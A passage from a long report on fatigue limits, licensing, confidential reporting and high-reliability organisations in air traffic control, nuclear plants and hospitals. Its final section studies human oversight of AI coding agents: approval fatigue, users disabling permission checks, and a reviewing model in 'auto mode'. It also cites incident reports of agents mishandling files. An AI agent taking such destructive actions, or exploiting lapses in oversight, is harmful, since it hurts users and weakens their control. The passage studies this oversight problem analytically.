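The FAA panel compared the rules with 747,177 records from 10,363 controllers for the first ten weeks of 2024. That is about one record per controller per day, including days off.

| Limit | Shifts that broke it | Share of relevant shifts |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 10 hours on an operational shift | 470 | 0.1% |
| At least 9 hours off before a morning shift | 562 | 1.0% |
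| At least 8 hours off before a midnight shift | 148 | 0.4% |

Most shifts therefore complied. The 1% figure is based on about 55,000 morning shifts, apparently only those that followed an evening shift, since controllers worked about 3,400 morning shifts a day in January, enough to exceed 55,000 in that month alone. Dividing the 562 breaches by all 747,177 records would give a rate about 14 times lower. The 0.4% figure likewise covers only midnight shifts that began on the day the controller's previous shift ended.

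Some of the breaches were severe. Across all types of shift, 442 began after less than eight hours off, and 192 of them after less than four. One controller finished a ten-hour evening shift at 1:15 a.m. and started again at 6:45 a.m. Another apparently had only 50 minutes between two eight-hour shifts.

The panel warned that its analysis was exploratory and needed checking against fuller data. The records didn't include the reasons for apparent breaches. A common explanation was that controllers spent part of the time on non-operational duties, which some limits don't cover. The panel knew of no error or accident connected with these shifts. Its figures are good evidence that the FAA needed to investigate, but weak evidence of how often overtired controllers were directing aircraft.

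According to the panel, FAA policies allowed some of the most extreme schedules. Four controllers worked at least 30 days in a row, and one of them worked all 70 days of the period, with night shifts on all but one. Another's shifts began about three and a half hours earlier each day, so the controller had to live on a day of less than 21 hours. Reactor operators could not have worked these schedules, because they must have a 34-hour break in every nine days.

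About 18% of the controllers' runs of consecutive workdays lasted six days, and 1.6% lasted seven or more. Roughly a quarter of controllers averaged 40 to 60 hours a week.

The most common problem was a schedule that complied with a weak limit. On an average day in January, 487 of the 703 controllers who worked overnight had already worked a day shift that ended the same day, as the 2-2-1 schedule requires. Nearly all had the mandatory eight hours off between shifts, but in the studies the panel cites, controllers slept an average of only about two and a half to three and a half hours in that time.

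When US transport regulators set limits for commercial drivers in 1937, they pointed out that a driver with eight hours off also has to eat, dress and travel, so cannot get eight hours of sleep. The FAA's old limit for controllers still had the same problem almost 90 years later.

### Why controllers work long or badly timed hours

Staff shortages are the most obvious reason limits on working hours are not kept. A facility without enough controllers has to use overtime, combine positions, postpone training or ask supervisors to direct traffic. These measures keep aircraft moving that day, but fatigue accumulates if they continue for months.

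Part of the shortage came from how the agency planned staffing. The FAA panel found that the model behind the agency's main staffing standard left out the time controllers spend on training, testing new equipment and safety programmes, so a facility could meet its target and still need overtime to get this work done. The agency also had a second, different set of staffing targets, developed by a group that included the union.

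Scheduling can make a shortage worse. Facilities post schedules at least 28 days ahead, often with overtime already included, so they have little room to respond when bad weather pushes traffic into the evening. Schedules also reflect controllers' commutes and childcare, which can leave some hours overstaffed and others understaffed. The panel suggested scheduling overtime in part-shifts to cover the busiest hours, instead of whole extra shifts.

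Controllers' preferences are harder to judge. A 2014 report by the Transportation Research Board, part of the National Academies, described the 2-2-1 schedule as popular. The panel disputed this, citing a 1999–2000 survey of more than 4,000 controllers. Of the respondents, 86.5% named fatigue or sleep problems as a disadvantage of their shift system, and the most common complaint about the 2-2-1 schedule was quick returns to work. Controllers most often preferred to work the same shift for weeks or months before changing.

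These accounts are compatible, since a controller can value a long weekend and hate the sleepless night that makes it possible. Controllers' answers depend largely on whether they are asked about the whole week or its parts. The panel's survey data were about 25 years old, and the panel wanted the FAA to survey controllers again before choosing a replacement schedule.

Earlier research may also have helped keep the 2-2-1 schedule in use. Some FAA studies found it no worse than the alternatives, or even better. But one compared it with five night shifts in a row, and others with rotations that the panel also expected to be very tiring. Those studies give little reason to keep the schedule when less tiring designs are possible.

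### Rest periods and staffing since 2024

On 19 April 2024, after receiving the panel's report, the FAA's administrator ordered longer rest periods for controllers (Whitaker, 2024, *Updated Fatigue Rules*). They were to have at least 10 hours off before any shift and 12 before a midnight shift. The agency had 90 days to make the change. He also told managers to find out why controllers had exceeded the existing limits and to prevent further breaches, without punishing anyone for past ones.

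The panel had urged the FAA to eliminate the 2-2-1 schedule. The new rest periods make its usual form impossible, though Whitaker did not ban it by name. If a midnight shift starts at 10 p.m., the previous shift must now end by 10 a.m., which rules out a normal day shift. A facility could move the midnight shift to the following night. In the earlier example week, the controller would then finish on Saturday morning instead of Friday morning and have 57 hours off instead of 81.

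In July 2024 the FAA and the controllers' union announced that they had agreed on the longer rest periods and on limits to consecutive overtime assignments. If facilities follow these rules, the traditional 2-2-1 week should have disappeared, although versions with longer gaps may survive. The FAA would need to repeat the panel's audit with newer records to confirm this.

The United States was still more than 3,000 air traffic controllers short of its target after a recruitment campaign, according to Rogelberg's *Facing a decadeslong shortage, the FAA has now hired more than 2,000*. In June 2026, shortages were still affecting several major airports, and the FAA extended its relief measures for the Northeast (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Extends Northeast ATC Staffing Relief*).

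Will Wright, an air traffic controller in Atlanta for 22 years, retired earlier than he had planned because of the long government shutdown in 2025 (Hurt, 2026, *This air traffic controller was driven to retire after a federal shutdown*). One case can't show how many other controllers left, but each departure matters more at a facility already short of certified staff. Another shutdown deadline was approaching in December 2026.

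In September 2026, more than 400 people who identified themselves as controllers told the Washington Examiner that the system was at breaking point (Giaritelli, 2026, *Hundreds of air traffic controllers come out against FAA and NATCA*). That is about 3% of the workforce, and unhappy controllers were probably more likely to respond. Their complaints are a reason to look at overtime records, but we can't tell from them how much overtime controllers in general are working.

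The FAA's management has put more emphasis on making better use of its existing controllers. Wagner (2026) reported in *Air traffic controllers are still waiting on 2.8% of their congressionally approved* that Bryan Bedford, Whitaker's successor, held back most of a pay rise until this improved. The agency and the union reached a deal in October. Its terms, described by Ryan (2026) in *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase*, include electronic-style time tracking like that at other federal agencies, local guidelines that match schedules to expected traffic, and priority for transfers to the most understaffed facilities.

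Better time records could fill one of the gaps the panel identified if the FAA uses them to monitor fatigue as well as productivity. Matching schedules to traffic could reduce overtime, but it could also make shifts less regular.

The FAA also hired a record 2,235 trainees in the 2026 fiscal year. They won't relieve tired colleagues immediately, because certified controllers have to help train them, and a trainee in an assistant's position can add to the lead controller's workload. The agency has revised its staffing targets too, so the official shortage could shrink without any increase in the number of certified controllers at work.

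### The NRC's 2026 proposal

While the FAA was lengthening controllers' rest, the NRC moved to relax some of its own rules. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, would let plants depart from the normal hour limits for up to 60 days during a "sequestration event". In such an event, staff stay on site because of unavoidable outside conditions, such as severe weather, a public health emergency or a failure of local infrastructure. A plant that needed longer would have to apply for an exemption.

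The substitute limits for the 60 days would be consistent with those the NRC authorised during the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic limits compare with the normal ones as follows.

| | Normal operation | 2020 pandemic exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Most hours in any 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Most hours in any seven days | 72 | 86 |
| Rest between shifts | 10 hours, with some exceptions | 10 hours |
| Days off for operators on 12-hour shifts | Average of 2.5 a week | At least 6 in any 30 days |

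Under the pandemic limits, an operator could work up to 14 shifts of 12 hours in a row. With six days off in 30, an operator could average about 67 hours a week, compared with 54 in normal operation.

The NRC argues that the current rules make exceptions for emergencies at the plant but not for events outside it that keep staff on site. During those events, plants have to grant waivers or request exemptions, which takes time when managers are already busy. If a flood closes the roads, the relief crew can't arrive, and limits agreed in advance are safer than limits improvised during the flood. Staff who live on site also don't commute, so they have more of their time off for sleep.

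The main objection is the length of the relief. A storm may close roads for a few days, but 60 days is long enough for lost sleep to build up, and people may sleep badly in temporary beds at work. A waiver also requires a supervisor to assess each person who will work extra hours, whereas the exception would cover staff without individual waivers. The NRC could reduce these risks by setting a shorter initial period and requiring plants to report how much their staff work and sleep.

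The proposal would also end plants' annual fatigue reports to the NRC, though plants would keep the records for inspectors to examine. The agency says the reports have shown few waivers, with numbers falling since 2009, and takes this as evidence that the limits work. But a waiver permits someone to work longer, so a low count doesn't show that operators are rested, just as the low official count of fatigue errors did not settle Quigley's complaint. Hours worked under the new exception would need no waiver, so the count would not include them.

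Two smaller changes would affect how plants notice tired staff. More plants could carry out fatigue assessments by video, as long as a trained person was in the room with the employee. Refresher training on fitness for duty, which covers how to spot impairment in colleagues, would normally happen every two years instead of every year.

The NRC (2026) presented the whole package as a way to cut unnecessary burdens without weakening protection. It estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. The estimate also covers changes to plant security and drug testing, so it doesn't show what the fatigue changes alone would save.

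The law firm Pillsbury, which offers to advise companies on the changes, thinks they could benefit both plants and safety. It predicts resistance only from unions, over drug-screening equipment in a separate proposal for very small reactors. The fatigue provisions may simply have attracted less attention. They take up a few paragraphs of a 253-page document that Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) calls an omnibus, and the public had about a month to comment.

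The separate proposal, published in May 2026, goes further and would let companies design their own fitness-for-duty programmes, including fatigue rules, for some small reactors. To qualify, a company would have to show either that the reactor needs no operator action to keep the radiation dose from an accident within 1 rem (roughly three years of natural background radiation in the US), or that no credible operator or maintenance error could push the dose above that level. Looser limits make sense where a tired person can do less harm, but only if the company's safety analysis has correctly identified what that person could do.

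Comments on the June proposal closed on 27 July 2026, and the proposal was not yet final in late October. On 28 October, gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the same executive order. Until the NRC issues a final version of the June proposal, plants must follow the existing limits and keep submitting annual fatigue reports.

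## Licensing, retesting, reporting and peer review

Limits on working hours can keep operators rested, but a rested operator may still have forgotten how to handle an emergency. US nuclear plants therefore test their reactor operators every year and take them off duty if they fail. Air traffic controllers and hospital clinicians face looser checks.

### A reactor operator's licence

A trainee typically spends 18 months to two years learning one plant before taking the licensing examination, which consists of a written paper and an operating test. Part of the operating test takes place in a simulator that copies the plant's control room. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 55.40 Implementation* requires the NRC to use a single national set of standards to prepare and grade both parts of the examination. Under *§ 55.35* of the same code, an applicant who fails can apply again after two months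 if the employer certifies that they are ready. After a second failure, the wait is six months.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses* sets the conditions for holding a nuclear plant operator's licence. A licence lasts six years and is valid only for the plant named on it. To keep it active, the operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before working alone again. The minimum is little more than one normal week's work every three months, so it mainly stops people from returning unprepared after a long absence.

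Operators must also complete requalification, a programme of training and testing that runs in continuous cycles of no more than two years. They take a written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. In the standard programme, they practise responding to losses of coolant, electrical power and feedwater every year, and to a longer list of faults, such as control rods that won't move, every two years. Plants may instead design their own programme from an analysis of the job, if the NRC approves it. The Code of Federal Regulations sets the same two-year maximum for newer reactor designs.

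Plants can stage these emergencies in a simulator. A rule that took effect in 1987, eight years after Three Mile Island, introduced the requirements for simulator training and testing (Federal Register, 1994). A crew that goes a decade between scrams gets almost all of its emergency practice in the simulator. Simulator training is close to the remedy Bainbridge proposed for skill decay, and it has the limit she identified, which is that instructors can only rehearse faults somebody has thought of.

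The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024) tells inspectors to check that, when an operator fails, the plant takes them off shift and gives them more training and a new test. The new simulator scenario must change every event enough to require different actions, so the operator can't pass by remembering the last one. If more than 20% of a plant's operators or crews fail, the NRC records a performance deficiency against the plant. A failure rate of 50% can lead to a broader inspection of the plant's training.

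The plant normally writes and grades these tests, although it needs to fill its shifts with the people it is testing. NRC inspectors therefore watch part of an annual test and review at least four simulator scenarios and ten individual tasks. The NRC can give its own examination if it loses confidence in the plant's.

High pass rates show that crews meet the plant's standard, but the standard depends on how hard the scenarios are. In the Halden experiment, half of the licensed crews failed the harder version of the tube-rupture emergency. If annual tests were that hard and used the same time limits, many plants would probably exceed the 20% threshold.

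### Certifying controllers and hospital staff

A new US controller studies at the FAA's academy in Oklahoma City and then works live traffic at a facility beside an instructor who can take over. The controller certifies on one position at a time and often needs two or three years to qualify on every position in an area. Certification in one area doesn't carry over to another, because routes and local procedures differ.

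Certified controllers must work their positions regularly, take refresher training and pass medical examinations. Supervisors watch them work, listen to recordings and can withdraw a certification until the controller has retrained. Under the more formal European rules, a controller's authorisation for a unit expires after at most three years, and renewal requires an assessment of practical skill.

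Watching controllers at work is a better check of everyday skill than a simulator test, because the traffic is real and plentiful, but it is a poor check of how they would handle something rare, such as a conflict-prediction aid that fails to give a warning. Controllers also keep learning after they certify. Several studies that Schroeder and colleagues reviewed found more operational errors among controllers in their first five years after certifying. Newer controllers may also work busier hours or harder sectors, so inexperience may not explain all of the difference.

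Intensive care has no equivalent of the reactor operator's annual test. An American doctor needs a state licence, which most states renew without testing clinical skill. Hospitals usually expect certification from a specialist board as well. Doctors certified by the American Board of Internal Medicine can stay certified by answering about 30 questions online each quarter or by taking a longer examination every ten years. Nurses pass one national licensing examination at the start of their careers, and specialist certification in critical care is optional for them.

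| | Minimum recent practice | Repeated test of knowledge | Repeated practical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor operator | 56 to 60 hours a quarter | Every two years | Every year, in a simulator |
| US controller | Regular work on each position | During refresher training | Supervisors' observation of live work |
| Intensive care doctor | No national minimum | Quarterly questions or a ten-yearly examination | Usually only a resuscitation course |
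| Nurse with critical care certification | 432 hours in three years | None, with enough continuing education | Usually only a resuscitation course |

Hospitals review doctors' results and complaints about them, but these reviews depend on which events happen to occur. A doctor may go years without managing a particular emergency, and nobody will know whether they still could. Resuscitation courses are the main exception, because staff practise on a manikin, usually every two years. A 2012 review by Yang and colleagues suggests this is not often enough. It found that advanced life support skills faded within six months to a year, faster than knowledge did.

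Evidence that retesting improves care is weaker. Older American internists hold certificates that never expire, so Hayes and colleagues (2014) compared them with internists who had to recertify. They found no difference between the two groups on ten measures of care at four veterans' hospitals. However, the study covered only 105 doctors in outpatient clinics, and those with lifetime certificates had more experience. Reactor operators can't be compared this way because all of them have to requalify.

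### How confidential reporting works

Tests measure what people can do when they know they are being watched, while confidential reporting is meant to reveal what goes wrong at other times.

The best-known reporting scheme grew out of a crash near Washington in December 1974. A TWA crew misunderstood when they could descend, and their plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the FAA began paying NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, because pilots were more likely to trust an agency that could not punish them.

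Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA analysts read each report, phone the sender if something is unclear, and then remove the name and other identifying details. They send back the part of the form with the sender's name on it as proof of having reported. If a hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. The anonymized reports go into a public database that researchers can search.

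The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. Someone who reports a breach within ten days can also avoid a penalty if the FAA learns of it another way, provided the breach was accidental and the person had not broken the FAA's rules in the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on record.

Controllers have had their own reporting scheme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, since 2008. A committee of three considers each report, with one member each from FAA management, the controllers' union and the FAA's safety oversight office, and all three must agree. They can recommend training for the controller without discipline, or ask the responsible FAA office to correct a confusing procedure or faulty equipment. The scheme excludes deliberate violations, crime, drug or alcohol use and false reports.

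The transport department's inspector general warned in 2012 that the FAA did not verify much of the information in controllers' reports because of the confidentiality rules. The FAA also had no formal way to check whether the committees were applying the exclusions properly. Without such a check, controllers and the public might come to see the scheme as an amnesty. But controllers would soon file fewer reports if investigators could freely use them against the people who sent them.

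Formal protection for staff who report problems doesn't guarantee that they will report them. After television showed videos of guards sleeping at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, *Peter Stockton's Comments to NRC's Regulatory Information Conference Seminar* blamed complicity among the guards, who shielded colleagues from discovery. It also described a continuing fear of self-reporting in some cases. A year before the scandal, the plant's owner had rejected a request to spend $150,000 on the guards' ready room to help them stay alert. Staff who see such a request rejected may conclude that reporting a problem is pointless.

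### Why report counts can't measure safety

The number of reports depends on how many events happen, how many of them people notice, and how many of those they report. Suppose controllers notice 1,000 errors one year and report 10% of them. The next year they notice 800 and report 20%. Reports rise from 100 to 160, although controllers noticed a fifth fewer errors.

The FAA's count of operational errors rose by 53% between the 2009 and 2010 fiscal years, and the agency said its new confidential reporting scheme had encouraged controllers to come forward. The inspector general looked separately at en route centres, where software had detected errors automatically for years, and found a 39% rise that greater willingness to report could not easily explain. Errors had probably become more common as well as better reported, which the overall count alone could not have shown.

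Reports can also miss most of what happens, as they did with the close calls near Reagan National. In 2012, federal inspectors found that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the harm identified in a review of Medicare patients' records. Many staff had not recognised the harm as something to report.

Voluntary reports are much better at revealing kinds of hazard than at measuring how often they occur. One pilot's report that two runway signs look alike is enough to justify checking them, even if other pilots said nothing. To find out whether new signs helped, the airport needs a rate that does not depend on voluntary reports, such as the number of times radar recorded an aircraft on the wrong runway, divided by the number of flights.

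### Peer review in the nuclear industry

The Three Mile Island crew never received a warning about a similar fault at Davis-Besse. Circulating such warnings is one of the main jobs of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US utilities set up nine months after the accident. INPO reports, in the NRC's national report on nuclear safety, that every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant has always been a member. Members pay for almost all of its budget of about $110 million a year.

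INPO works mainly through visiting teams. A full peer review brings about 18 to 25 specialists to a plant, many of them on loan from other utilities. They watch operators on shift and in a simulated emergency, follow maintenance work, interview managers and compare what they find with INPO's standards, which often go beyond federal rules. They write up any large enough gap as an "area for improvement", INPO's Jeff Place said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). Plants host a full review or a smaller visit about every two years, and INPO monitors their data in between.

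The team gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and presents the results to the utility's chief executive. The score is private, and members may not pass reports outside their companies. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO reports from a campaign group that had requested them. INPO argues that staff would not speak frankly if their words could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But if INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and has not told the NRC, it must make sure the NRC finds out.

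The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal power to close a plant. It first puts pressure on a company's chief executive, then on its board, and can finally suspend the company's membership. Wallace, a former utility executive, recalls in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (2011) that some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and that a review by senior executives then gave it more authority. He says its pressure has led to shutdowns and changes of leadership.

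In early 1988 INPO sharply criticised the management of the company that ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, and its chairman and president soon left. But the NRC had already shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. Private criticism seems to have worked best once a regulator had shown that the company could lose its plant.

### Shared liability and insurance

Utilities accept this scrutiny partly because one company's accident can cost the others money. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each plant carries about $500 million of insurance against claims from the public. If claims exceed that, every reactor owner must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. Devanney, a blogger who is highly critical of the NRC, argues that owners created INPO because Three Mile Island made them realise they were insuring each other.

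The explanation is incomplete, because claims from Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, too little for other owners to have to contribute. Losing public support was more expensive. Wallace counts 100 new plants cancelled after the accident. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which considered INPO as a model for oil companies, likewise wrote that an industry's reputation "ultimately turn[s] on its lowest-performing members" (quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*).

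Nuclear plants insure their own equipment against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gives the insurer copies of its evaluation reports, and the results affect members' premiums. A utility that ignores a bad review may therefore pay more even if nothing has gone wrong. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the reasons its system works, along with numerical grades, confidentiality and pressure from the industry.

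New companies have less reason to join. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the other eight said it was too early to commit because nobody yet knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. A small reactor may need lighter reviews than a large one, but an accident at a start-up's plant could still turn the public against other companies' plants.

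### Whether INPO has made plants safer

The industry's record improved greatly after INPO began work. According to Wallace, a typical plant shut down automatically about seven times a year in the 1980s and hardly ever by 2011, while its output rose from 63% to 91% of the maximum. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* is the best-known account of INPO as a success for self-regulation.

Every US nuclear utility joined INPO, so there is no group of similar American plants without it to compare against. Other things also changed. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. Those closures would have raised the average even if the remaining plants had stayed the same. Davis and Wolfram (2012) found that plants produced about 10% more electricity after states opened their power markets to competition and large companies bought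 reactors. Even the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, credits several causes, including the NRC, in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020).

The absence of another core-melt accident in the US since 1979 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. US plants have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years in that time, so the true rate could still be as high as one accident per 1,500 reactor-years, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, 95 reactors would have an accident about every 16 years on average.

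Comparing the periods before and after Three Mile Island also gives only weak evidence of improvement. Wallace counts about 400 reactor-years before the accident. If the risk had never changed, a single accident in 4,900 reactor-years would have had about an 8% chance of falling in the first 400. The fall in shutdowns is better evidence because shutdowns were common enough to show a trend, although most were not dangerous.

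Regular reviews did not prevent a serious near miss at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the NRC, the plant's owner and the wider industry had all failed to follow up what they knew from earlier leaks elsewhere. Lochbaum (2016) notes in *Rapid Regulator Response* that on the day the NRC reported how badly the corrosion had reduced safety margins, it also announced that it had rated Davis-Besse among the country's best plants.

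The NRC now wants to inspect less, partly because the industry performs well. Its staff have asked for approval to streamline inspections, in a paper the NRC links to an executive order on reducing unnecessary burdens. Ho Nieh, the agency's chairman, told Camacho that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Another senior official said at a conference that INPO had sometimes spotted a decline before the NRC did (NRC, *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*, 2026).

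Relying on INPO in this way would be a change. In 1991 Congress's audit office, the GAO, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although the NRC had sometimes left it to INPO to send out a safety alert. The good record developed while both organisations were inspecting plants, so it can't show that either would have been enough alone. The public would also lose information, because the NRC publishes its ratings while INPO's more detailed scores stay private. The NRC's ratings don't separate most reactors, though. NEI Magazine reports that 90 of 95 were in the top category for 2025.

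### High-reliability organisations and normal accidents

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley asked why some organisations that did dangerous work had so few accidents. They spent long periods on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at a power company that ran a nuclear plant. They called such organisations high-reliability organisations.

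On aircraft carriers, young crews with high turnover launched and landed jets about a minute apart on a crowded deck. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) found that even the most junior sailor could stop a landing on seeing a danger, and that several people listened to each exchange to catch mistakes. When the workload rose, decisions passed from the highest-ranking person to whoever knew most about the problem. At busy air traffic centres, colleagues gathered behind a controller with heavy traffic and pointed out possible conflicts.

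These practices address weaknesses that experiments have found in individuals. A controller whose attention lapses may miss a conflict, but two colleagues watching the same screen are less likely to miss it too. This is the best argument for the high-reliability view that an organisation can be more reliable than any of its members. *High reliability organizations*, a blog survey of the debate, lists other features researchers have identified, including leaders who put safety first, constant training, and learning from near misses.

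In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that, like nuclear plants, are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small faults can combine in ways that nobody has foreseen and operators can't see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to another, so there is little time to work out what is happening.

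Perrow thought organisations could not solve the problem of accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because the two properties call for opposite kinds of management. Operators facing an unforeseen fault need freedom to use their judgement, while fast-moving events require everyone to follow central instructions exactly. Backups can make matters worse by adding parts that can interact. He blamed the Three Mile Island accident, in which several small faults combined, on the system rather than its operators.

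Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested both views against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No weapon had gone off by accident, which seemed to support the high reliability view, but Sagan found a long series of near misses in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, for example, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. It was a false alarm that occurred because a training tape was simulating an attack just as a real satellite came into view.

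Some of the danger came from safeguards. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its missile-warning radar in Greenland so that the crew could confirm whether the base had been attacked. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one had exploded and destroyed the radar, commanders might have concluded that a Soviet attack had begun.

Sagan also found that organisations hid or played down their mistakes, because officers wanted to protect their careers and their units. Learning from near misses, one of the main features of a high-reliability organisation, depends on people admitting to them. The same incentive helps explain why guards covered for each other at Peach Bottom.

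La Porte and Rochlin replied in 1994 that they had never claimed any organisation could be free of accidents, and that they had described how some organisations worked so well without offering a recipe for safety. They answered Perrow's dilemma about management by pointing to the carrier crews, who followed strict procedures in routine work and deferred to expertise when something unexpected happened. Perrow and Sagan responded that the Berkeley team had paid too little attention to power, production pressure and self-interest.

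The two theories are hard to test against each other because neither predicts an accident rate. Perrow's supporters can say that a complex plant with 40 years of safe operation has not had its accident yet. If a high-reliability organisation has an accident, its admirers can say that it had stopped following the practices that made it reliable.

Perrow and the Berkeley team may also have been describing different systems. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, and colleagues argued in 2009 that air traffic control is fairly loosely coupled, because planners deliberately keep aircraft far enough apart to give controllers time to correct mistakes. If so, the Berkeley team studied some organisations where Perrow would expect good management to work. Perrow also suggested in his book making systems simpler or slower where possible, instead of relying on exceptional people to run them.

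### The problem of studying only successes

The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that already had good safety records. Even if all of them trained constantly, organisations with poor records might train just as much, in which case training would not explain the difference. A good record may also be partly luck when accidents are rare. The researchers would need to study similar organisations with bad records, or record each organisation's practices first and then track its safety. Proposals to run AI laboratories as high-reliability organisations have the same gap in their evidence.

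Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) compared survey answers from nearly 2,900 workers at 63 US nuclear sites with each site's safety performance. Sites where staff rated the safety culture more highly tended to perform better that year, with weaker signs of a link to performance the following year. The link with later performance is the more useful result, since a good year may itself lead staff to speak well of their plant's culture.

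INPO's scores could provide a stronger test. It has scored every US nuclear plant repeatedly for decades, and researchers could check whether low scores were followed by more scrams and equipment failures than high scores. They could publish the overall result without naming any plant.

### High-reliability programmes in hospitals

Hospitals have borrowed many of these practices, including short daily safety meetings, reporting of near misses, and training for junior staff in challenging senior colleagues. Cincinnati Children's Hospital started a broad programme of this kind in 2006. Muething and colleagues (2012) reported that serious safety events fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 patient-days, adjusted for outpatient work. However, the hospital itself decided which events counted, and there was no comparison group.

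The best-known result comes from intensive care units in Michigan. Staff followed a checklist when inserting a central line, a tube that runs into a large vein, and nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, much as a junior sailor could stop a landing. Pronovost and colleagues (2006) reported that across 103 units, the average rate of bloodstream infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of central-line use within 18 months. Again, all of the units were in the programme, so there was no comparison group.

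England then tried to repeat this success in about 200 units, which joined in groups at different times. Bion and colleagues (2013) found that infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.5 per 1,000 days, but infections were falling just as quickly in units that had not yet joined. Without the staggered start, the programme would probably have received the credit. The units that had not yet joined may have copied the practices early, since the Michigan results were well known, or other infection-control campaigns may have caused the fall.

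Better evidence supports training operating-theatre teams. The US veterans' health system taught surgical staff to hold briefings, use checklists and speak up, with methods airlines had developed for their crews. Neily and colleagues (2010) found that surgical deaths fell by 18% over a year in 74 hospitals that had received the training and by 7% in 34 that had not yet received it. The hospitals did not join in random order, so those that went first may already have been improving faster.

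## Studies of people who supervise AI systems

A programmer who lets an AI agent run commands on a computer does a small version of an operator's job, without being licensed or retested for it. The agent takes many steps, nearly all harmless, and the programmer has to notice the rare one that would delete the wrong files or publish a password.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. An overseer can do this by taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, or working with it so that the two do better together than either would alone. Most recent studies measure how well people catch errors, so we can compare them with older vigilance experiments.

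### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally needed the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these permission prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The problem resembles alarm fatigue in intensive care.

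A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of commands if one in a hundred were dangerous. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so they do push back on some requests, but people can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger.

Users' settings are clearer evidence that they want fewer prompts. By June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule that let the agent run any shell command without asking, and another 43% had rules with nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

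These figures come from Anthropic and describe its own product. The company published the later ones to explain why it was replacing most prompts with "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews risky actions. It also has a commercial interest in agents that can work longer without stopping.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving each step to stepping in when something went wrong.

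That strategy works only if users notice that something has gone wrong, and a count of interruptions doesn't include the problems they missed. In Metzger and Parasuraman's simulator, controllers noticed conflicts later when they only monitored aircraft. Growing trust may not explain the whole trend. Manual approval was the default setting, and some users may simply have learned how to change it, as Anthropic acknowledges in a text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

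Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under deadline pressure. Repeated approval may therefore come from habit or hurry rather than trust.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for even an alert user to judge the action, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. Like accident investigations, these reports leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how risky automatic approval is.

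### Reviews of code written by agents

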